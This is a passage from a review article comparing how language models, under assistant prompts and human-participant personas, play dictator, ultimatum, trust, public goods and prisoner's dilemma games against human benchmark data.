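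Each model answered in free text and then converted its own answers into numbers. A model that confused the amount kept with the amount given would record a selfish split as a generous one, or the reverse. This error would not change an equal split, so it matters less for the main finding than for the claim that departures from an equal split were mostly generous. Several of the models were also small. Qwen has 7 billion parameters, and Haiku, Flash and the two minis were their developers' lighter versions.

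Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, used the same one-line assistant prompt in several games and compared the results with the human data that Mei and colleagues had used. They collected 100 valid answers per role from each of four models: GPT-4o (the November 2024 version), DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025), Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) and Qwen 2.5 7B. In the dictator role, GPT-4o gave $50 out of $100 every time, as GPT-4 had for Mei and colleagues. DeepSeek and Qwen also gave significantly more than people, while Llama did not.

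Einwiller and colleagues singled out this same Qwen model as self-interested, but it can be more selfish than other models and still give more than people do. The prompts also differed. Wang and colleagues included a worked example in which the dictator keeps $60 and gives $40, which may have influenced the answers.

The four models were less uniform in the other games. As ultimatum proposers, only Qwen offered more than people. In the public goods game, DeepSeek contributed more than people and Qwen contributed less. As ultimatum responders, every model except DeepSeek would accept less than people would. GPT-4o named $1 as its minimum every time, which either a very accommodating player or a perfectly selfish one could do. When Wang and colleagues replaced the open question with a list of 21 amounts, the choices changed significantly in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and role.

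A 2026 study from the Perm campus of HSE University in Russia suggests the same, though with less detail. According to Российская газета's *Нейросети значительно охотнее человека готовы помочь с финансами* (2026), a newspaper story from July, models playing dictator gave 41% to 68% more than people. If that is relative to the 28–30% that the story reports for people, the models gave roughly 40% to 50% of the money. When the rules also let the dictator take money from the other player, the models did so 29% less often than people. The story leaves out the names of the models, the prompts and the title of the paper, so readers can't tell whether these were assistant prompts. Petr Parshakov, who leads the project, also co-wrote *Гендерные различия в игре диктатора* (Parshakov, Paklina and colleagues, 2026), a journal article that repeats a 1998 dictator experiment to see whether models reproduce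 gender differences. The article may come from the same project, but it addresses a different question.

### The same game in three wordings

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much models dislike inequality. In their dictator game, the recipient can refuse the offer, but the dictator then keeps everything. Refusal can't hurt the dictator, so a selfish dictator offers nothing.

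The prompts present the game in three ways. In one no-role prompt, the user is the recipient, the money "must be divided between us" and the model decides how much "to offer to me". Another describes Player A and Player B and adds "You are Player A." In the third, an advice prompt, the model helps Player A, whose objective is to get as many points as possible. The table gives the average share offered in each case, calculated from the paper's regressions for prompts that did not ask for a rationale.

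| Model and release date | Divides with the user | "You are Player A" | Advises Player A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo 2 13B (November 2024) | 51% | 54% | 53% |
| Phi 4 (December 2024) | 54% | 45% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 (May 2024) | 49% | 49% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) | 46% | 45% | 1% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning (April 2025) | 36% | 44% | 30% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus (April 2025) | 34% | 47% | 35% |
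| Mistral Small 3.2 (June 2025) | 29% | 51% | 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (March 2025) | 16% | 44% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Cook and colleagues conclude that most models favour equal splits. This is clearest when the model is Player A. Eight of the ten models then offered between 44% and 54% on average, but only four did when the recipient was the user. The lower averages may reflect a mix of offers, because several models' offers clustered near zero and near half. Five models advised Player A to offer little or nothing, but the advice prompt states a selfish goal and the other two prompts do not. More surprisingly, OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral 7B still recommended about half.

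Gemma 3 never offered anything in the dictator game, even to its own user. It also played a "pie game", in which the other player chooses which share to take. A selfish divider does best there by splitting the money equally, and Gemma 3 did so when it played with the user. It therefore seems to have offered zero in the dictator game because of the payoffs, rather than answering zero regardless of the game.

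### What an equal split reveals about fairness

To get from these offers to a preference, Cook and colleagues used a utility function that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. A player who earns *x* while the other player earns *y* has the utility

*U* = *x* − *α* max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* max(*x* − *y*, 0).

The parameter *α* measures envy, the dislike of having less than the other player, and *β* measures guilt, the dislike of having more. A player with both at zero is selfish. Cook and colleagues swap the two letters.

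Suppose a dictator divides a total of 1 and gives the share *p*, so that *x* = 1 − *p* and *y* = *p*. For gifts of up to half, only guilt matters:

*U* = (1 − *p*) − *β*(1 − 2*p*) = (1 − *β*) + (2*β* − 1)*p*.

Utility rises with the gift if *β* is greater than ½ and falls if it is smaller. The reason is that giving away $1 costs the dictator $1 but narrows the gap between the players by $2. For gifts above half, envy takes over:

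*U* = (1 − *p*) − *α*(2*p* − 1).

For gifts above half, the dictator's utility falls as the gift grows, for any *α* of zero or more. A dictator with *β* above ½ therefore gives exactly half, and one with *β* below ½ gives nothing. If *β* is exactly ½, the dictator is indifferent among all gifts from nothing to half.

If a model always gives half, we can therefore infer only that its *β* exceeds ½, and it could be 0.6 or 6. Similarly, Gemma 3 always gave nothing, so we know only that its *β* is no greater than ½. The function also can't explain the dictators in Einwiller and colleagues' study who gave away most of the money, unless they enjoy having less than the other player.

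Cook and colleagues got more precise figures by adding random noise to the utility. In their model, the probability of each gift is proportional to exp(*U*/*λ*), where a larger *λ* means noisier choices. Their estimates of guilt, converted from logarithms, are 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick and between about 1.5 (Phi 4) and 3.7 (OLMo 2) for the other models. They quote human averages of about 0.42 for guilt and 0.49 for envy from a meta-study by Nunnari and Pozzi. If the meta-study uses Fehr and Schmidt's lettering, the two figures should be swapped, but both are below ½ either way.

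The problem of the lower bound remains even with the noise. Relative to an equal split, a gift below half lowers utility by (2*β* − 1)(½ − *p*), and a gift above half lowers it by (1 + 2*α*)(*p* − ½). The probabilities therefore depend only on the two ratios (2*β* − 1)/*λ* and (1 + 2*α*)/*λ*, which are not enough to determine the three unknowns. For example, *β* = 0.75, *α* = 0 and *λ* = 0.1 give the same ratios, 5 and 10, as *β* = 1, *α* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.2, so both sets of values predict the same choice probabilities.

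So the evidence supports a *β* above ½, and hence above the human average, for most of these models, but it doesn't support the estimated size of the difference. Estimates above 1 are also hard to take literally. A player with such a *β* would throw away $1 of its own money to reduce its lead by $1, and the dictator game doesn't test whether a model would do that.

### Hiding the game and steering the model

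Cook and colleagues then tried to make the models less generous through "prompt masking", their term for giving the same payoffs a different story. In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price, so any discount is a gift. Other versions involve a traveller with leftover yen and a landlord who could lower the rent.

Offers usually fell, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the currency versions. OLMo 2 gave its user about 51% in the plain game but 15% in one of the yen versions, and Phi 4 went from 54% to 37%. But Phi 4 offered 53% in another yen version, and Gemma 3's offer rose from zero to about 13% in the landlord stories. Cook and colleagues think masking works partly because it keeps the model from recognising a famous experiment and recalling what people do in it.

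The masks also change the model's role. In the yen stories, the user owns the money and asks "What should I choose for p?", so the model is giving advice. In one landlord story, the question is how large a reduction the tenant can expect, so the model is making a prediction. Giving a stranger a discount is also unusual in business, whatever one thinks of sharing a gift of money. The lower offers therefore can't show that hiding the social setting reveals a more selfish preference in the same player.

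Steering a model internally can change how it plays without changing the wording of the game. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in a few words, such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent". They recorded the model's internal activity for both and took the difference, which they call a control vector. Adding a multiple of this vector while the model plays pushes it towards one description or the other. They built the vector from the currency-trader story, but it also worked in the ordinary dictator game. Steering towards self-interest moved offers towards zero, and steering towards fairness moved them towards half. At extreme strengths, even Gemma 3 made equal offers.

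Personas had much less effect. The researchers added one of 60 fictional Americans to the prompt, such as a 54-year-old secretary in Dallas, and collected roughly 25,000 answers per model. The persona explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% in every other model's. Most models kept to a fairly equal split and justified it in the character's terms. A model playing an accountant, for instance, called 45% a practical balance that gave both sides a reason to accept.

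### Offers that the other player can reject

The accountant's reason is a mistake, because a refusal costs the dictator nothing in this game. Phi 4 made the same mistake without a persona. Its explanation for offering 40% was that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%, which is true of the ultimatum game. Some apparent generosity in a dictator game may therefore come from a model playing the ultimatum game instead.

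In a real ultimatum game, Araujo and Uhlig found even larger offers from some models. They tested Mistral 7B v0.2 (December 2023), Llama 3.2 3B (September 2024), Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024), a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) and GPT-5 mini (August 2025). People offer about 40% of the pot. Averaged over all prompts, including the advice prompts, the models' offers ranged from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 62% for Mistral and 68% for Llama 3.2.

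When a model played for itself, its offers differed by type of opponent. DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.2 and Mistral offered between 11 and 33 percentage points more to a person than to another AI, while Gemma 3 offered 8 points less to a person and Llama 3.3 offered 22 points less. But only the prompt with an AI opponent makes clear that the model is an AI too, while the prompt with a human opponent gives the model no role. The differences could therefore come from the opponent or from the model's own role.

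How generous DeepSeek appeared depended on the size of the stake as well as the opponent. According to the regressions, its offers to another AI fell from about 54% of $10 to about 6% of $10,000. Its offers to a person stayed at 50% throughout.

The models also had to explain their offers, and many explanations gave rejection as the main danger. Mistral, for example, advised a user to keep $1 and offer $9 because the other side would probably accept. In a later version of the paper, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the apparently altruistic offers reflect this risk, though they caution that a stated reason may not be what produced the offer. People almost never reject 40%, so offers this high are much larger than they need to be to avoid rejection. Llama 3.3 offered another AI nearly everything in the $10 game, yet as a responder it would accept an offer of about 10% on average.

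Araujo and Uhlig assumed that a person accepts any offer of 25% or more, and calculated how much of the highest possible payoff each model gave up. Playing for itself against a person, Llama 3.3 gave up 97% and GPT-5 mini 60%. Llama mostly offered far too much. GPT-5 mini offered about 18% on average, so a person would presumably have rejected many of its offers.

Polachek and colleagues compared ten leading models' offers in the ultimatum and dictator games, using the villagers' instructions as a no-role prompt. Only five models offered more in the ultimatum game, as a player who took the veto into account would. Four models were consistently more generous than people, two were consistently less generous, and how the other four compared with people depended on the stake.

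### Models that reason before they answer

GPT-5 mini is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before it answers. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared reasoning models with similar models from the same developers. Their no-role prompt began "You are participating in a study" and paired the model with "another participant", which hints at a human player. They ran each game 100 times per model.

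In the dictator game, the model divided 100 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who would receive double. In the public goods game, four players each decided whether to contribute 100 points, which the experimenters doubled and shared equally, so a contributor got back only 50 of its own 100 points. The table shows each result first without reasoning, then with it.

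| Models | Average dictator gift | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) → o1 (December 2024) | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking (both December 2024) | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) → R1 (January 2025) | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), extended thinking off → on | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

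Reasoning lowered giving in all four model families, and in two of them it almost ended cooperation. Claude changed much less. DeepSeek-V3 gave away half as dictator but hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, even without reasoning, so a model's giving in the dictator game may not show how it will play other games.

The fall in dictator giving brought three of the four families close to the human average of 28%. DeepSeek-R1 came closest, at 27.6%, but its standard deviation was only 4 percentage points. It almost never gave nothing or split the money equally, both of which are common among people. Cook and colleagues found a similar drop in three Phi 4 models when the recipient was the user, from 54% for the ordinary model to about 35% for the two reasoning versions. But all three offered about 45% when they played as Player A.

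Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps. It contributed to the public good in 96% of trials when it answered at once and in 33% when it first wrote out fifteen steps. Asking it to reflect on its answer and respond again reduced contributions by 58%. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and they could introduce goals that the instructions had not given it. In one trial, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

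Reasoning helped an individual model but not a group. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, the reasoning model o1 earned more than the GPT-4o players in its group by contributing less. But all-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups averaged 740.

Li and Shirado suggest, but did not test, that training on human feedback rewards cooperative answers, while reasoning techniques carry over a competitive outlook from games such as poker. Cook and colleagues offer the simpler possibility that a model which recognises a textbook problem gives the textbook solution, like an economics student. In a one-shot public goods game, that solution is to contribute nothing.

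These results affect how far the equal split still holds, because reasoning is now standard in leading assistants. Most of the evidence that assistants play generously comes from models released between 2023 and early 2025 that answered without reasoning. Even GPT-5 mini, released in August 2025, is more than a year older than the assistants of late 2026, which may play differently again.

### Repaying trust

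A receiver in a trust game is in much the same position as a dictator, except that the other player took a risk by sending the money. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested the public web versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (later renamed Gemini) between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players began with 12 points. The sender could pass 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, the amount was tripled, and the receiver could return any part of its new total. The researchers compared the models with 82 women who had played a similar game in an earlier experiment.

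When given no role, a condition the researchers call the "unspecified persona", the models sent about half their points in a one-shot game, as people did. They returned 23% to 32% of what they held, compared with 17% for people. When told to play a selfish person in the one-shot game, Claude returned 0%, ChatGPT-4 7% and Bard 17%.

When the same two players met for six rounds, Claude and Bard were less generous than people even without a selfish prompt. People returned 34% in the first round, twice as much as in a single game, presumably because they had a relationship to protect. ChatGPT-4 returned 51%, but Claude and Bard returned only 17% to 21%. If the sender gives 8 points, the receiver ends up with 36 and has to return 22% of them for the sender to break even, so a sender who gave Claude or Bard 8 points would have lost points.

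The models also reacted little to each other. When a human receiver returned 10 percentage points more, the sender passed about 14 points more in the next round. ChatGPT-4 and Bard as senders showed almost no such response, and Claude passed slightly less after a higher return. The procedure may be one reason. The researchers asked each chatbot to play five of these repeated games against itself in a single request, so it wrote both players' moves and never had to wait to see whether the other player would repay its trust.

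## How does a model play when it is told to be a human participant?

A model that plays as a human participant sometimes adjusts to changes in a game as people do, but its choices rarely vary the way people's do. In the dictator game, many models mostly give either nothing or half. In the prisoner's dilemma, some models cooperate almost every time and others almost never. After the first experiments with human roles, researchers had reason to expect a closer match.

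### Early matches with human data

Aher and colleagues began this line of work in 2022. In their ultimatum game, the model completes a sentence about whether, for example, Ms. Huang accepts Mr. Wagner's offer. They tested five OpenAI models with every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10 and averaged the acceptance rates over 10,000 pairs of names. With the largest model, text-davinci-002, the simulated responders almost always accepted $5 or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1. The acceptance rates were close to those in earlier studies of people. With the smaller models, the size of the offer hardly affected acceptance.

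The ultimatum game was an easier test than a dictator game would have been. A responder can only accept or reject, so a single acceptance rate describes the whole distribution of answers to a given offer. A dictator with $10 has eleven whole-dollar choices, so a model could match the average gift without matching the distribution. The models' training data also almost certainly included descriptions of the ultimatum game. Aher and colleagues wrote new material for their other three experiments to guard against such exposure, but they kept the ultimatum game in its standard form.

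The names produced some consistent differences between the simulated people. Pairs of names that were more likely than average to agree on $2 were also more likely to agree on $3, with correlations above 0.9 among offers of $1 to $4. Gender had a large effect. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man about 20% of the time. Human experiments have also repeatedly found gender differences, but not always the same ones, so there is no settled human result to compare with this gap. A model could match the overall human acceptance rate and still be wrong about men and women separately.

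In another of their experiments, some models failed to answer as people would. The simulated participants had to estimate quantities that few people know, such as the melting point of aluminium. Real people's estimates vary widely, but with three newer models (text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4), on every question at least half of the simulated people gave exactly the right answer. Aher and colleagues call this "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suspect that it comes from training assistants to be more truthful.

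In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave each simulated player a biography. The 53 personas played the sender in a trust game, and each stated its beliefs, desires and intentions before choosing an amount. The amounts varied somewhat between personas. One GPT-4 player with "a strong belief in the goodness of humanity" sent all $10, while an analyst who knew nothing about the other player sent $5.

To find out why the personas sent money, the researchers compared the trust game with a version in which the receiver could not return anything. They call this version a dictator game, although the experimenter still tripled the gift. In another comparison, the player chose between a sure payment and a 46% chance of a good outcome. In one version, the outcome depended on whether another person was trustworthy, and in the other it depended on a plain gamble. The table compares GPT-4 with people in earlier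 experiments.

| Choice | People | GPT-4 personas |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average sent when the receiver can repay | $6.0 | $6.9 |
| Average sent when the receiver cannot repay | $3.6 | $6.3 |
| Relied on another person | 54% | 72% |
| Took the gamble with the same odds | 29% | 21% |

GPT-4's choices changed in the same direction as people's in both comparisons, but by different amounts. When the receiver couldn't repay, people sent 40% less, while GPT-4 sent only 9% less. In the other comparison, GPT-4's preference for relying on a person over a gamble was about twice as large as people's. The personas' $6.3 gift is much closer to what assistants gave than to the $3.6 that people gave.

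Xie and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GPT-4 shows high "behavioral alignment" with humans. By this they mean that the same factors influence the model and humans, and that their repeated games develop in similar ways, so a model can meet the definition without matching the human distribution. They also ran 16 repeated trust games between pairs of personas and looked for three patterns common in human play. With GPT-4, receivers usually returned more than the sender had passed in 14 games, the ratio of money returned to money sent stayed fairly stable in 14, and the amounts were free of frequent swings in all 16. The counts for GPT-3.5 were 10, 9 and 7. Smaller models did worse in the one-shot games too. Llama 2 13B, for example, did not send more when the receiver could repay.

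### A hundred thousand simulated dictators

Ma tested the human role in the dictator game on a much larger scale, with ten models. They were three sizes of Llama 3.1, two each of Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Each model played 10,000 trials, each time as a new, randomly generated person. The person's profile gave an age between 20 and 60, gender, education, marital status, race, Hispanic background, household income, occupation and industry, with options from two large American surveys. It also included one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, which classify people by four either-or traits, such as introversion or extraversion.

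The game also varied. Both players started with the same sum, and the dictator received an extra $10 to $100 to divide. The recipient was a friend, a stranger the dictator would never meet, or a stranger the dictator would meet afterwards. In some trials, the dictator could also take money from the recipient.

Ma ran the experiment in two designs. The Sense of Self design uses a human-participant prompt with a persona, in which the model takes on the person's identity and plays the game. The Theory of Mind design uses a prediction prompt, in which the model predicts what a person with that profile would do.

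When the models played as a human participant, most bunched their choices at nothing and half. These are also the two most common human choices, but many people choose other amounts. Llama 3.1 70B had the most continuous spread of choices, though it didn't match people's. Size made no consistent difference within a model family.

The comparison with humans is inexact because the benchmark comes from Engel's meta-study, whereas Ma's trials mix friends with strangers and include games in which the dictator can take money. Nobody has measured how people would behave in this exact mixture. Still, the mixture is unlikely to explain the missing middle amounts, because varying the person, the recipient and the stake should, if anything, spread choices out.

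Ma also asked whether the models' giving changed for the same reasons as people's. Ma estimated how 14 factors affected the share given and compared the direction of each effect with earlier human studies. A factor counts as a match if its effect is statistically significant and is in the same direction as in the human studies. The highest possible score is 12 rather than 14, because human studies disagree about the effect of household income, and temperature is a software setting that people don't have. The table gives the results for the models playing as the person.

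| Model | Usable trials out of 10,000 | Factors matched out of 14 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9,633 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 9,561 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,997 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 8,271 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,442 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4,582 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,020 | 8 |
| Phi 3 14B | 2,980 | 6 |
| Phi 3 3.8B | 773 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 535 | 1 |

Like people, GPT-4o gave more to a stranger it would meet later and less when it could take money. Its giving did not vary significantly with the age, education, gender, marital status or any of the personality traits of the person it was told to be, and it did not give significantly more to friends. A lack of data is unlikely to explain this, since there were more than 9,500 usable trials.

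Llama 3.1 405B matched ten of the twelve factors that could match, missing only age and the size of the stake. However, a match requires only that the effect go in the right direction, and with 9,000 trials even a very small effect can be statistically significant. Llama 3.1 70B came closer to a continuous spread of gifts but matched only seven factors. The best model therefore depends on whether a researcher wants a realistic range of choices or realistic differences between groups.

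The models also had to calculate both players' final payoffs, and Ma dropped every trial with wrong arithmetic. As the usable-trial column shows, five of the ten models lost more than half of their trials, and Qwen 2.5 7B lost about 95%. The payoffs are easiest to calculate when the transfer is zero, so the remaining trials may contain too many zeros. The two models with the lowest scores also had the fewest usable trials, so a real effect could easily fail to reach significance. These problems matter little for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which kept over 95% of their trials.

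Asking for a prediction instead of a choice did not help much. GPT-4o rose from two matched factors to four, Llama 3.1 70B rose from seven to ten, and Llama 3.1 405B stayed at ten. To check the persona design, Ma also tested DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model, and concluded that it was no more human-like than the others. By this count, though, it matched ten factors, as many as the best of the original ten models.

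The models explained each decision, and Ma counted words in the explanations that psychologists associate with compassion and empathy. If the explanations reflected human motives, these words should have been more frequent when the gifts were larger. Some categories of words were more frequent with larger gifts, but others were less frequent, even within one model. Ma cautions that a model may write a plausible reason after the fact, so the word counts are weak evidence of how it decided.

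Models can also overestimate how much people give. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2024) gave chatbots the instructions from 108 dictator experiments in 12 countries and asked how 1,000 people in the relevant country would choose. In the 94 standard games, GPT-4 predicted average giving of 42.4%, while the real participants gave 30.6%. It correctly predicted peaks at nothing, half and everything, but it predicted that 22.3% of people would give nothing and 21.6% would give everything, compared with 34.7% and 8.5% in the 41 experiments that reported full distributions. The extra people giving everything would alone raise the average by about 13 percentage points, slightly more than GPT-4's whole error. Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat did worse and often misunderstood the task.

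### Human roles in the prisoner's dilemma

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that models cooperate more than people in prisoner's dilemmas, and that they differ from people across model generations and prompting strategies. Models told to play as humans still differ from people, but they don't always cooperate more.

In *Homo-silicus*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2025) tried to reproduce an experiment first run with Japanese university students. *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the original, in which 162 students each played 30 one-shot games with different partners. Both players started with 100, 200 or 400 yen and could keep the money or send it to their partner, who received double. If both sent 100 yen, each finished with 200. If only one sent it, that player finished with nothing and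 the other with 300. The students sent the money 45% of the time on average, and much less often when the stakes were higher.

Yamagishi and colleagues explain the decline with the idea of "moral bargain hunters", people who buy a sense of being good when it is cheap. The effect appeared when the same person faced several stakes and could compare their prices. Polachek and colleagues therefore gave each simulated student three games in one conversation, one at each stake. They collected 400 conversations from each model with the Japanese-student prompt. Cooperation rates were:

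| Model | 100 yen | 200 yen | 400 yen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 60% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 55% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 8% | 9% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7% | 6% | 5% |

No model reproduced the human decline. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 played almost like the selfish player of economic theory, and they never cooperated when the researchers reworded the instructions in terms of "Strategy A" and "Strategy B". In contrast, GPT-4 cooperated in 91.7% of first rounds when Mei and colleagues gave it an assistant prompt. But their game was repeated and their instructions differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the human role.

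The rise in cooperation for GPT-3.5 and Gemini may have little to do with money. Both models, along with GPT-4, cooperated most in the first game of the conversation and least in the third, whatever the stakes. GPT-3.5's cooperation rate fell from about 80% in the first game to between 20% and 30% in the third. Polachek and colleagues used four of the six possible orders. The 100-yen game was always first or last, and each of the larger stakes came second in half of the orders. If cooperation falls mainly between the second and third games, the smallest stake will have the lowest average simply because of its position.

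This also shows that a matching average can mislead. GPT-3.5 and Gemini's average cooperation rates across all three stakes were about the same as the students' rate at 100 yen. A researcher who tested only that stake, without varying the order, might have concluded that the models were good substitutes for students.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) studied whether models respond to a change of partner. The October 2026 experiment used five small open models and games of 100 rounds. The prompt described the player as "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies". It called the choices blue and yellow to make the model less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma. The points were the same as in Ye and colleagues' game, with 3 each for mutual cooperation, except that a lone defector got 4 instead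 of 5.

In the earlier experiment that served as the benchmark, people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when the experimenters shuffled the partners. This makes sense because a player who will meet the same person again can reward cooperation and punish defection, but has less reason to do so with a stranger.

The models didn't reproduce this drop. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round in both conditions. Falcon 7B and Gemma 7B stayed above 87% in both, and Gemma's fall from 93% to 88% was the largest of any model. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini did the opposite of people and cooperated more with shuffled partners than with a fixed one. Phi Mini's rate rose from 28% with a fixed partner to 50% with shuffled partners. If Gao and Raffo had averaged the two conditions, Phi Mini would have looked similar to people, at 39% compared with about 42%.

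This much cooperation was not necessarily bad play, since Qwen earned 300 points in each condition because its opponent cooperated too. People averaged 212 with fixed partners and 157 with shuffled ones. The prompt also instructed the supposedly human player to choose only to maximise its total points, which could conflict with playing as a typical person would.

The shuffled condition only roughly matched the human one. The prompt told the model that its opponent would change, but the model actually played an agent without memory rather than a succession of different people. Each model also seems to have played only one 100-round game per condition, so the smaller differences between conditions may be due to chance, though chance is unlikely to explain why three models cooperated almost all the time in both. Although the study is recent, its models are small and mostly date from 2024, so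 its results are weak evidence of how the leading assistants of late 2026 would play.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the wider literature finds human-like behaviour in aggregate and more deterministic behaviour in more capable models. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, which nearly always defected when playing as Japanese students, fit this pattern. Qwen does not, because its play was completely uniform despite having only 7 billion parameters. The finding of human-like aggregate behaviour is also weaker than it sounds, because the averages for GPT-3.5 and Phi looked human only when they combined games in which the models didn't respond as people do.

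### Which humans?

All of these comparisons depend on who is in the benchmark. Ma points out that much of behavioural science relies on participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Models' training text also comes disproportionately from North America and Europe. A model may therefore match the usual benchmark because both reflect the same part of the world, so the match would not show that the model can represent people elsewhere. Ma cites earlier research in which models' psychological profiles most resembled those of people from WEIRD societies.

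A model can also miss such a benchmark even if it understands people. Ma's simulated players are all American, but their characteristics are combined at random, so they may not resemble a real sample of Americans, and the benchmark they are compared with is a consensus drawn from many experiments. Developers may also have trained a model not to treat people differently by gender or race. That would be sensible for an assistant, but it would make the model miss a benchmark that contained a real difference between groups.

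Even within one country, whether a model seems to play like a human can depend on which people it is compared with. Yamagishi and colleagues ran a similar prisoner's dilemma with 479 non-student residents of suburban Tokyo. At the lowest of three stakes, 300 yen, 84.6% cooperated when both players chose at the same time. The students averaged 45% across their stakes. Age seems to explain much of the gap, since residents aged 20 to 24 averaged 47% across all three stakes. A model that cooperated 60% of the time would seem too cooperative compared with the students but too selfish compared with the residents playing for 300 yen.

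A researcher has to match the procedure as well as the population, because the same people can behave differently under different procedures. When the Tokyo residents played a single game for 1,000 yen and could send any part of it in steps of 100, they sent only 32% on average. Many who sent nothing in that game had cooperated at the lowest stake when they could compare several stakes.

In their later ultimatum experiment, Polachek and colleagues compared the models with a very different group, villagers in Northeast India. The 916 participants played for stakes of 20 to 20,000 rupees, from less than two hours' wages to about 1,600 hours' wages. The villagers offered a smaller share as the stakes rose, and only one of the ten models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, steadily did the same. The original experimenters had worded their instructions to draw out low offers, so a model that offered about 40%, as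 proposers usually do elsewhere, could look too generous here.

Models may not do worse just because participants live outside the English-speaking world. Capraro and colleagues found that GPT-4's errors in predicting dictators' gifts did not differ significantly between English-speaking countries and others. But their sample included only experiments with instructions available in English, so it may have left out the populations the model had the least information about.

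A fair test would name a population in the prompt and compare the model with people from that population who played the same game. The experiment with Japanese students comes closest, although it used 400 copies of one student to represent 162 different people. If the prompt specifies only a "human", the model could be playing as a member of any population, and the researcher's choice of benchmark can determine whether it looks generous or selfish. Qwen's result is harder to attribute to the benchmark, because its play would look typical only in a population where everyone cooperated in all 100 rounds, whether or not their partners changed.

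## What changes when the same model gets both prompts?

The results for assistants and for human roles mostly come from separate experiments, which differ in their models, stakes and instructions. A direct comparison would give one model the same game twice and change only the statement of who is playing. No study found so far does this with both an explicit assistant prompt and a human-participant prompt. Several studies come close, and in those a human role often changes a model's choices but doesn't reliably make them more like people's.

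Two experiments that happened to use the same version of GPT-4o give a rough idea of how much the role matters. Under an assistant prompt, GPT-4o gave $50 out of $100 every time as dictator in the study by Wang and colleagues. When Polachek and colleagues told it to respond as if it were human, it gave 43% to 48% on average, depending on the stake, even though their instructions pointed out that a dictator who gives the minimum leaves with the most money. DeepSeek-R1's giving changed far more, from 28% when Li and Shirado told it that it was participating in a study to almost nothing under Polachek and colleagues' prompt. But the remark about giving the minimum could explain that drop by itself, so neither pair of results isolates the effect of the role.

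### Asking for a human answer once or twice

Polachek and colleagues' ultimatum experiment measures the effect of emphasizing the human role and has no assistant condition. According to their appendix, both versions of the prompt open with "Respond to the following prompt as if you are human". The second version repeats this instruction just before the request for a number, in a sentence they call "human emphasis", so the version without that sentence is still a human-participant prompt. The dictator prompt has the same opening, so the offers of all ten models in both games show how they play in a human role.

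Polachek and colleagues queried each model 3,000 times, using five stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees. The human data doesn't include the largest stake. The table gives the average offers. The figures for the repeated request are the baseline average plus the effect estimated in their regressions. The villagers in the original experiment offered 19%.

| Model | Human request made once | Human request made twice | Compared with the villagers' 19% |
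|---|---:|---:|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 11% | Closer |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 5% | Closer |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24% | 22% | Closer |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 30% | Closer |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 45% | No change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 38% | Almost no change |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5% | 35% | Slightly further away |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% | Further away |
| GPT-4 | 22% | 37% | Further away |
| Opus 4.1 | 19% | 40% | Further away |

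The model names here are the paper's, but the identifiers its appendix lists for "Opus 4.1" and "GPT-5.1" belong to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

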